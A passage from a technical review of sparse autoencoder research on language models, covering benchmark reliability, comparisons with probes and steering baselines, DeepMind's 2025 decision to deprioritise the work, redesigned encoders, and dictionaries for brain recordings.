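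Chanin, who had led the work on absorption, audited six of these measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). Chanin first ran each test five times on the same public SAE with different random seeds, so any variation in the scores was noise. The table shows how far apart two scores from single runs need to be before the difference is reliable at the 95% level.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
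|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the version of probing with five datasets. They found a gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the best baseline, which is too small to establish by comparing two single runs. They averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the version with 113 datasets would measure what training adds much better.

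The audit next tracked SAE scores during training. With 500 latents deleted, scores on both deletion tests fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also compared four closely related SAE designs, with three training runs each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated differences between the designs from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, including the original probing test with one latent, a different design scored best in each of the three runs.

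The third check used artificial data with 16,384 planted features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and compared each test's ranking of them with how well they actually recovered the planted directions. Probing agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 for single features that the SAEs could be expected to learn. But it did a poor job of distinguishing among good SAEs. Nearly all of them scored above 0.99 with 16 latents, although their recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

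Targeted probe perturbation had essentially no correlation with recovery at its usual setting of 10 latents. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation with recovery of 0.65 at 10 latents and −0.64 at 500. It also ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true directions, below 11 of the trained SAEs. Chanin recommends abandoning both deletion tests. The check against planted features has the same limitation as other artificial data, and it could not cover automated interpretability or RAVEL, which need real language. But the falling scores during training come from a real language model, so the case against the two tests doesn't depend on artificial data alone.

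Even a reliable average interpretability score can mislead, because it usually counts every latent equally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs with thousands of latents each. The ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input in the median SAE, and over 30% in some. The latents that contributed most were systematically harder to interpret, and more of them were near-duplicates. They barely affect an average over randomly chosen latents, but anyone tracing a model's computation through its latents will encounter them constantly.

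## Negative results on practical tasks and Google DeepMind's decision, 2025

Researchers can test whether SAEs are useful by comparing them with simpler methods on practical tasks, which doesn't require knowing a network's true features. The large studies of 2024 made few such comparisons, mostly against weak baselines. Between October 2024 and March 2025, several groups compared SAEs with stronger baselines on detecting concepts, steering models and removing knowledge from them.

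### Probes on 113 datasets

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets of short texts with yes-or-no labels. The tasks ranged from easy ones, such as recognising the names of basketball players, to hard ones, such as guessing whether a newspaper had put a headline on its front page. The researchers recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text and trained classifiers on them.

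To build an SAE probe, the researchers passed the model's activations through a Gemma Scope SAE and kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They then trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those latents. They compared the probe with five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

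Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to lose when good data were plentiful, because an SAE discards some information. They thought SAEs might help when data were poor, since a choice among a few meaningful latents leaves less room for error than a choice among all possible directions. They therefore tested four hard conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples |
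| Imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped |
| Shifted data | Test texts altered, for example by translation, in eight datasets |

Their main test measured whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary classifiers improved results. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data, then measured its AUC on separate test data. Adding a method can make the result worse. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data, while logistic regression scores 0.90 and 0.89. Adding the SAE probe then lowers the test AUC from 0.89 to 0.88. Picking methods by their test scores would have hidden such losses and made SAEs look better than they were.

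With plentiful, balanced data, the SAE probes scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including them slightly lowered the average test score. With scarce or imbalanced data, they scored best in validation on up to 40 datasets, but the average test score still did not improve. For noisy labels and shifted data, validation scores would have predicted test performance poorly, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better with noisy labels and often generalised worse to shifted data.

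One latent shows how a probe can fail on shifted data. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its automatically generated label, "mentions of living rooms", did not specify English. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing latents whose labels seemed irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two shifted datasets, much less than the shift had lowered it.

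### Gains that disappeared against better baselines

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes used the whole text, taking each latent's highest activation on any token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the SAE probes at first seemed to do much better:

| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE wins |
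|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Highest activation on any token | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two, chosen on validation data | Better of last-token and attention probes | 8.7% |

The middle row compares a probe that uses the whole text with one that uses only the last token. Bricken and colleagues' baseline also used the whole text, but it took the highest value of each raw coordinate across the tokens. This works poorly because a single coordinate usually has no meaning by itself. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the concept lies along (1, −1). The first token's dot product with the concept is 2, but taking the highest value of each coordinate gives (1, 1), whose dot product with the concept is 0.

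The attention probe in the last row avoids this problem. For token activations x₁, x₂ and so on, its output is

Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v)

where v is a learned direction for the concept. The weights wₜ sum to 1 and are largest for tokens that overlap most with a second learned direction, q. The probe thus learns both what to detect and where in the text to look for it.

SAEs also seemed to have an advantage in finding faults in datasets, but logistic regression revealed the same faults. One SAE latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that the grammar dataset CoLA labelled as correct. A vote among three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent for punctuation revealed that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers found both faults with logistic regression by examining the sentences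 where its predictions differed from the labels and the tokens it responded to most.

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels wrote that they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, but that promising results repeatedly misled them until they worked hard on a baseline. They still found the faults more easily with SAEs, because public tools for browsing latents already existed. A single probe might also miss a misleading cue that ranked only second or third in importance. On the mislabelled grammar sentences, a single SAE latent was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels.

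### Steering and unlearning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering. The concepts, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and the supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense, to catch detectors that responded to the word alone.

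In the steering test, a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for answering the user's request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any score is zero. A fluent response about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignored the user's question would therefore score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 1.33. The test measures whether steering can add a concept while keeping the response fluent and relevant to the request, which is harder than adding the concept alone.

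Prompting, or asking the model to include the concept, steered best, followed by finetuning, which trains the model's weights on examples. SAEs did worse at both steering and detection than difference-in-means, a simple method that subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from those on texts with it. Templeton and colleagues had found that similar differences steered Claude badly, but they had used only one or a few prompts, whereas difference-in-means used 144 examples here.

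In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models. Setting a biology latent to zero had little effect, but setting it to a negative value made the model fail some questions, with few side effects outside biology. Removing several topics required editing several latents at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing finetuning method.

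Their test covered only questions that a model got right in all 24 possible orders of the four answers. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that 172 of the 1,273 questions qualified for the older model and 522 for the newer one. This restriction is sensible because unlearning can only remove knowledge that a model already has, but it means the results are not directly comparable with scores on the whole question set.

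### Harmful requests under new jailbreaks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own test in a post in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings that trick a model into complying. The task mattered in practice, and the team thought SAEs might have an advantage on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental features of its training data.

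The team used 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and a shifted set of 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The training set included four jailbreaks, and the shifted set used two new ones. The team also added harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The shifted set used different requests of this kind, such as asking for synonyms.

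A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted set. A probe on the best single latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents did almost perfectly on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team then trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, which contains everything the SAE preserved, to test whether the limit on the number of latents had hurt performance. The table shows how much lower their AUC was than that of probes on the original activations. The second row is for an SAE with extra training on conversations.

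| SAE | Training | Ordinary test | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With extra training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The losses are negligible on familiar prompts but substantial on shifted ones. The SAE therefore discarded information that the linear probe needed to generalise, and an ordinary test would not show this.

SAEs did help the team clean its data. A latent for question marks was among the best at separating the two original datasets, because only the harmless one contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE.

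Another experiment addressed latents that are active on more than about 10% of tokens, which are often hard to interpret. The usual L0 penalty does not discourage them because it depends only on average activity. Two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens incur the same penalty as one active on 20% and one never active. The team added a penalty on squared frequency, which is twice as large for the second pair (0.04 against 0.02). This largely eliminated the very frequent latents with only a small increase in reconstruction error.

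### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They planned to spend less effort on understanding and improving SAEs, and more on comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. They would still use SAEs as one of their tools, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour. They said they might return to the research if someone made progress on its main problems.

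The Google DeepMind team thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but still considered work on them valuable. They recommended that other researchers put much less effort into improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, and more into finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

The harmful-intent experiment was only one reason for the decision. In the discussion below the post, one author attributed the change of view to failures on several practical tasks, known defects such as absorption and missing features, and successes that mostly seemed contrived or limited to discovery. Team members disagreed about how much weight the new experiment deserved.

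Some of these negative results came from overlapping groups of researchers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the 113-dataset study and the post, and Conmy worked on both the unlearning study and the post. *AxBench* came from a separate group, mostly at Stanford. The overlap makes the agreement between the results weaker evidence, but these researchers had also helped create Gated SAEs and Gemma Scope, so they had no obvious reason to want SAEs to fail.

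The post describes the decision of one team at Google DeepMind and is not evidence that AI companies in general were giving up on SAEs. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception, but that result covers one task and does not show what Apollo's research priorities were. Kantamneni and Engels mention that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had designed its recent SAEs to steer well. Anthropic published work in 2025 that used closely related sparse dictionaries to trace computations in language models.

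### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results come from tasks for which SAEs have no special advantage. In detection, steering and unlearning, a researcher names the concept first and then acts on it. A supervised probe for that concept can use all the information in the activations, and an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more than that. Prompting is good at steering because developers train language models to follow instructions.

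An SAE can instead help when the researcher is trying to find out which concept matters. For example, someone who wants to know what makes people click on headlines can check which of an SAE's thousands of latents predict clicks. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer in advance, even if the concept itself is familiar, such as surprise.

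This distinction fits the results well. Researchers found the question marks, full stops and mislabelled sentences by looking through latents without knowing what was wrong. The distinction also explains why better baselines repeatedly outperformed SAEs in detection, since every new baseline could learn from the same labels.

But even with this distinction between known and unknown concepts, sparse autoencoders fall short of the original hopes for them. Templeton and colleagues had hoped that latents could reveal when a model was lying, and lying is a known concept. The researcher who explained the DeepMind decision agreed that using sparse autoencoders to find unknown concepts remained promising, but considered this a weaker claim than saying that they decompose the activations completely and clearly.

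Discoveries made with sparse autoencoders also need to be compared with what simpler methods find. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced two of the discoveries with logistic regression. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, noted that a simple search of the training data by meaning had worked well in an exercise where investigators looked for a model's hidden objective. An incomplete dictionary can also mislead. Someone who relied on the "living room" latent would find the concept in English texts and wrongly conclude that it was absent from French ones.

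Peng and colleagues do not claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts. The first version of their paper had "Not to Act on Known Concepts" in its title. In the later version, they dropped this phrase and mentioned increasingly positive results for known concepts, especially where cost matters.

Marks raised a different objection. The DeepMind experiment tests whether sparse probes, which use only a few concepts, generalise better than ordinary ones, and he argued that even with a perfect SAE they might not. He thought a fairer test would let a person use the latents' labels to decide which ones a probe may rely on.

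This is a strong objection to using the sparse probes as evidence about recovery. Kantamneni and colleagues had conceded something similar about their own study, and Smith and colleagues were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should win. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the network, or the SAE may have missed the right ones. But the objection does not explain why probes on the full reconstruction lost AUC, since those probes had no limit on the number of latents. It also does not matter to an engineer who only needs a detector, because the linear probe was better.

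### Training data, design and the choice of latents

The SAEs might have failed because their training text was a poor match for the test. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained mainly on ordinary documents, and even those for the chat models were not trained on the models' own replies. SAEs tend to miss concepts that are rare in their training data, so conversations and disguised requests were a hard test for them.

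To test whether the training data were at fault, Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs entirely on conversations and gave existing ones extra training on them. Both methods improved the sparse probes about equally, but the extra training closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the mixture made no significant difference, nor did resetting some latents so that they could learn new concepts. The loss of AUC in the reconstruction fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. Training data therefore explain part of the failure on this task, although the team warned that its experiments might be too noisy to detect small differences.

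Newer SAE designs had not helped much by the end of 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE, from the original ReLU version to designs published 14 months later. Probing improved slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAEs with more active latents gave better probes, so the push for sparser codes may have made probing worse. A future design might still do better, and the DeepMind team saw promise in a recent change that reduced absorption.

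A more successful defence of SAEs, at least for steering, is that the latents were poorly chosen. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label latents, then tested them on *AxBench*. They report that SAEs came close to LoRA, an efficient form of finetuning. They also found that good steering may not require very sparse codes. The labelling and selection of latents thus partly explain the poor results of Wu and colleagues, which understated what the dictionaries could do.

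This considerably weakens the verdict on SAE steering, but it also changes what an SAE offers, because a supervised procedure again requires labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. Prompting needs no labelled examples, and it outperformed finetuning in the original benchmark.

### Why 138 studies disagree

Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude in their survey that many apparent contradictions come from comparing different things. Even a single latent can help with one task and hurt another. For example, removing the latents that identify language may improve a system that searches documents in several languages, but a system that has to reply in Finnish needs that kind of information strengthened.

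Classification studies disagree more directly. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE classifiers beat classifiers trained on the raw activations, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues found little or no advantage. Gallifant's baseline used only the last token, and Kantamneni's attention probes show how much a stronger baseline can matter. But both studies tried combining latents across tokens, so this alone cannot explain the disagreement. The studies also used different datasets, classifiers and methods of selecting latents, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

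The baseline was strong in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues that tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. It covers 32 languages, with 70 questions in each. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of how often the response is in the right language and how relevant it is. Lamsiyah and colleagues give these results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

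| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means on the raw activations | 84.5 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 |
| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 |
| Difference-in-means on SAE latents | 42.3 |

The raw activations scored 42.2 points higher, but the dictionary may not have caused the whole gap. The raw method used layer 20 and the SAE method used layer 25, and SAEs were available at only five layers. The benchmark's description is also inconsistent about which editing strength worked best for the SAE. Poor reconstruction alone does not explain the gap, because the SAE method added the reconstruction error back after each edit. Prompting was the best method in *AxBench* but did worse than the best direction here, so a ranking from one steering task may not hold for another.

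Results can depend as much on the starting point as on the method. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues strengthened sentiment-related latents in Gemma 2 2B, then had the model classify film reviews with four different prompts. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Without the edit | With the edit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3 | 82.5 | 37.2 |
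| 2 | 68.5 | 83.5 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 80.3 | 86.6 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 3.0 |

A paper that used only one of the prompts could report anything from a dramatic success with the first to a marginal gain with the last. The fourth prompt also works better without the edit than the first does with it, so rewriting the first prompt would help more than training an SAE. The smaller gains may reflect less room for improvement, though the experiment did not test this separately.

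To separate these causes, Lamsiyah and colleagues propose testing several dictionaries with the same rules for selecting latents and the same editing methods, alongside directions and probes built from the raw activations. Every method would get the same labels and amount of tuning. For a known concept, they advise starting with a well-tuned supervised probe. For steering, they advise trying directions in the raw activations before training a dictionary.

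## Autoencoders redesigned with classical methods, and dictionaries for brain recordings

The negative results of 2025 did not settle which part of an SAE was at fault. It could be the dictionary, or it could be the encoder, which computes each code in a single pass instead of searching for it as sparse coding does. The difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every activation vector.

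### Why one pass is not enough

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that a one-layer encoder can't recover every sparse code when there are more sources than dimensions, even if a search could recover them all.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with non-negative weights. Let dⱼ be the atom for source j and wᵢ the encoder direction for latent i. When only source j is active, latent i has to stay off, so wᵢ · dⱼ must be zero or negative, and ReLU turns a negative value into zero. When sources i and j are both active, with weights aᵢ and aⱼ, latent i computes

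aᵢ + aⱼ(wᵢ · dⱼ)

This equals aᵢ only if wᵢ · dⱼ is exactly zero, so each encoder direction must be at right angles to every atom except its own. That is possible only if the atoms are linearly independent, and an m-dimensional space can contain at most m linearly independent atoms.

The three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) show the obstacle, although a search would also fail on them because they are too few and too crowded. With the encoder direction (1, −0.75) used earlier, the horizontal latent does not respond to the diagonal atom, but its value falls from 1 to 0.25 when the vertical atom is present along with the horizontal one. A direction at right angles to both of the other atoms would avoid this error, but no such direction exists in two dimensions.

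JumpReLU and TopK have the same problem, because they also pass on the values they keep without correcting for overlap. O'Neill and colleagues did not measure the gap in these designs, leaving that for later work.

The theorem covers the worst case, since it requires exact weights for every possible sparse code. It is consistent with Makhzani and Frey's result that one pass can find the right atoms when they overlap little, because finding the atoms is easier than finding their weights. Other proofs show that a one-layer encoder can succeed on most codes drawn at random if its starting weights are close to the true dictionary. The theorem doesn't apply to encoders that refine their estimates over several steps, such as LISTA.

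O'Neill and colleagues tested how much the gap matters on typical data by generating eight-dimensional items from 16 sources, with three active in each item. They compared an ordinary SAE with one whose encoder had an extra hidden layer, and with sparse coding, which searches for each item's code. They scored each method by the average correlation between each true source and its matching latent.

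| What the researchers supplied | Result |
|---|---|
| The true codes, as training targets | The larger encoder scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE |
| The true dictionary | The larger encoder scored nearly 10% higher, and a search that started from the SAE's codes scored highest |
| Neither | Sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the others |

In the last case, the one that matters for a language model, the larger encoder recovered codes only slightly better, but both it and sparse coding learned dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one. When some sources were much more common than others, all the methods recovered less and sparse coding's advantage shrank.

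The results on a real model were less favourable to sparse coding. O'Neill and colleagues trained all three methods on one layer of GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 16,896 atoms for 768 dimensions. GPT-4o then described 500 latents from each dictionary and predicted which texts would activate them.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Active latents per token | Dead latents | Median description score (F1) |
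|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| SAE with a larger encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | None | About 0.6 |

The larger encoder gave a better reconstruction with fewer active latents, and its latents were easier to describe, although twice as many were dead. Sparse coding used about half as many latents as the SAE, so their reconstruction errors are not directly comparable. O'Neill and colleagues attribute sparse coding's low description score to poor training, which is plausible because they ran only 100 search steps per batch. They could not explain why the larger encoder did so well.

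They conclude that interpretable latents do not require a simple encoder. The scores support this, but they don't show whether a powerful encoder extracts features the language model cannot use, which was Anthropic's original worry. Testing that would require editing the latents and measuring how the model's output changes.

### The case for bringing the theory back

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, made the encoder's limits part of a broader argument. They start from evidence that networks represent combinations of concepts by adding their activations. In one image network, adding the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gives roughly the activations for a picture of both. They then argue that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify objects represents the hidden causes of its data up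 to a linear transformation. If those causes are sparse, compressed sensing gives conditions under which a search can recover them. Because nobody knows the true causes in real data, researchers have to test whether the recovered ones are interpretable instead of checking them directly.

If this is right, some SAE failures may come from poor inference rather than a lack of features to find. Klindt and colleagues suggest that poor inference might explain why SAEs trained on the same activations learn different latents, even though the uniqueness theorems imply a single correct answer.

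The first two steps still rest on conflicting assumptions. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem behind the first step assumes as many dimensions as causes, whereas superposition means there are fewer. Sums also lose information about which properties belong together. Adding the representations of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same total for a blue triangle and a red square as for a red triangle and a blue square. A network that can tell these apart must represent something more than the sum, and identifying the four concepts perfectly would not reveal it.

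### Matching pursuit inside an autoencoder

The matching pursuit autoencoder (MP-SAE) replaces the encoder's single pass with Mallat and Zhang's 1993 algorithm, which adds one atom at a time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes turning the algorithm's steps into encoder layers, so that training can adjust the dictionary through all of them.

For the signal (1.6, 1.2) and the usual three atoms, TopK with two active latents gave the oversized reconstruction (2.75, 1.54). MP-SAE selects the same two atoms but subtracts the first atom's contribution before computing the second weight, which gives (1.6, 1.54). The error's length falls from 1.2 to 0.34. The remaining error comes from the first weight, which matching pursuit never corrects.

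This should help most when features form a hierarchy. An atom for "dog" may overlap heavily with one for "animal", but once the encoder has subtracted "animal", the next step uses only what is specific to dogs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that MP-SAE recovers hierarchical features that ordinary SAEs miss. The paper also warns that a greedy method may not find the best code and may be fragile under extreme noise, although existing SAEs failed under such noise too.

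A later comparison from another group gives mixed evidence. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three designs on activations from three image networks, using three collections of photographs. They adapted the automated interpretability test to images by having one model caption each part of a picture and another predict a latent's activations from the captions. They also computed a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. These are the averages over the nine combinations:

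| Design | Share of latents active | Explained variance | Automated interpretability | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| MP-SAE | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

MP-SAE used far fewer active latents than the other designs and reconstructed the activations about as well. It was the most interpretable design on one measure and the least on the other. The ReLU dictionaries were hardly sparse, with half their latents active, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the designs would rank at equal sparsity.

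Chiaburu and colleagues checked the automated test in two ways. When they shuffled the captions, the score for one ReLU dictionary fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the captions describe. They also asked 16 people to do the same task for two MP-SAE latents, which responded to branches and water. Across 14 images, the people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but with so few images the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

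### Atoms tied to the data

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for vision models, change the dictionary instead of the encoder. An ordinary SAE's atoms can point in any direction, but each atom in an archetypal SAE must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. If the data consisted only of (1.2, 1.6) and (1.6, 1.2), every atom would lie on the line segment between them. This constraint leaves fewer ways for two training runs to differ, and Fel and colleagues found that their dictionaries were much more consistent across runs than ordinary ones. They also proposed a relaxed version that lets atoms move a short distance from the averages.

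Fel and colleagues also devised a score that measures how far a dictionary's atoms lie from real activations. Chiaburu and colleagues applied it to their three designs, none of them archetypal, and got values between 0.59 and 0.87, which they considered poor.

Keeping the atoms close to the data improves stability, but it can prevent the method from recovering the true atoms. If two sources along the axes always occur together, as in the two points above, no average of the data lies along either axis. The method then can't learn the true atoms, and every run may produce the same wrong dictionary.

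### Using the order of words

An ordinary SAE treats each token separately, although the topic of a text usually lasts for many tokens. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Bhalla and colleagues added a training term that encourages some latents to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens, while the others remain free to change with each token. Bhalla and colleagues report smoother and more coherent latents for meaning, without a loss in reconstruction. A related method by Lubana and colleagues splits each activation vector into a part that is predictable from the preceding text and a part that is new.

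A latent can also be smooth because the text repeats the same words. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore propose comparing temporal and ordinary dictionaries of the same size and sparsity on texts in which topic, word repetition and abrupt changes of subject vary independently. They also mention locally amortised inference, a 2026 method by Sun and colleagues that aims to close the gap between a shared encoder and a separate search for each input. They caution that a more accurate code may still not represent the linguistic features one is looking for.

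### Choosing how many latents to keep

The number of latents TopK keeps, k, can matter more than the accuracy of the code. In the experiment with 128 planted sources mentioned at the start, raising k from 20 to 50 cut the share of sources TopK recovered from 98.4% to 23.4%. A source counted as recovered if an atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it.

A larger k makes the true atoms harder to recover because more dictionaries can fit the data. In two dimensions, any two atoms that are not on the same line can rebuild every signal exactly if k is 2 and weights can be negative, so minimizing reconstruction error does not favor the true atoms. With k = 1, an atom must align with a source to rebuild that source's signals.

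*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows that reconstruction error can badly mislead someone choosing k. The test used 22 planted features and the same threshold of 0.9.

| k | Reconstruction error | Share of features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

The dictionary with the lowest error was the worst at recovery. The drop was less steep in another artificial test, from *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), where recovery fell from 100% at k = 32 to 86.7% at k = 128.

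The experiment with 128 sources tested an alternative to choosing k. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, divide the latents into groups, each with a target for how often its latents should be active. If a latent is active too often, training raises its threshold, much as in SAILnet, the spiking model of V1. They prove that a simpler version recovers the true features, assuming that the features are nearly at right angles, that few are active at once, and that no two occur together often. They believe this is the first such guarantee for a method of training SAEs.

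The method that Chen and colleagues describe as free of tuning still requires someone to choose the range of target frequencies. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that it recovered all 128 sources when the range covered their true frequencies, and 3.9%, or about five, when it did not. For a language model, nobody knows the right range of frequencies or the right k.

### Few tests against strong baselines

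Most of this evidence comes from comparing SAEs with other SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders, and Chen and colleagues compared their method with TopK and L1 SAEs on reconstruction, sparsity and agreement between runs. None of these comparisons tests a redesigned SAE against a linear probe on the raw activations or a steering direction made without a dictionary, so they are not evidence against the negative results of 2025.

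Xiao and Wilson show why better recovery or reconstruction can't replace such tests. Their method removes the uneven scaling that a network's output layer applies to different directions before training the SAE. On artificial data suited to the method, this raised recovery from 0.506 to 0.913. On three language models, they compared their SAEs with SAEs trained on each model's output scores, which keep the scaling. Their SAEs had lower error in all 18 settings when they measured it without the scaling, but the others reconstructed the output scores better in 17 of the 18. Xiao and Wilson tested label detection and steering separately, and do not treat better reconstruction as evidence of usefulness.

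### Dictionaries for brain activity

The 1996 model learned its atoms from photographs, and researchers then compared them with cells. Later work connected dictionaries more directly to brain recordings. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues, who learned non-negative sparse codes for words and used them to predict brain activity measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The sparse code predicted the fMRI signals about as well as a control code from an ordinary singular value decomposition, but in a test of how readable their dimensions were, the sparse code scored 92% and the control 46%. Fyshe and colleagues later used brain recordings while learning the codes, to bring them closer to the meanings reflected in brain activity.

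In 2023, Klindt and colleagues searched for interpretable directions in artificial image networks and in recordings of biological neurons responding to pictures. In both, combinations of neurons were on average easier to interpret than single neurons. In the artificial networks, K-means clustering, which represents each input with a single dictionary atom, gave more interpretable results than SAEs.

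This work gives neuroscientists another way to address the old disagreement over whether the brain represents properties in single cells, as Barlow proposed, or in patterns across many cells. If a combination of cells represents a readable property, an experimenter who studies one cell at a time will miss it. Klindt and colleagues suggest the answer may differ between brain areas, since population codes seem more common in motor control than in vision.

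A readable combination is not evidence that the brain uses it, or that the cortex maximises sparseness. Such studies also need random baselines, which are easier to obtain than in the earlier tests of V1 because researchers can compare a dictionary learned from recorded activity with a random one.

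## Circuit tracing, model audits and the search for unknown features

Most practical tests in 2024 and 2025 measured whether a dictionary could detect or change a concept that someone had already named. Since 2025, researchers have also used dictionaries to trace how a model reaches an answer, to find out what further training changed inside it, and to search web text for the origins of a behaviour. Dictionaries should be better suited to these tasks because the relevant concepts are often unknown at the start, though simpler methods sometimes find the same things.

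### From activations to computations

An SAE describes a model's activations at one point but doesn't explain how the latents at one layer produce those at the next. A block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) lies between the two sets of latents, and its nonlinear response makes it hard to tell which input caused which output. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to imitate this block. It computes a sparse code from the block's input and uses it to predict the block's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

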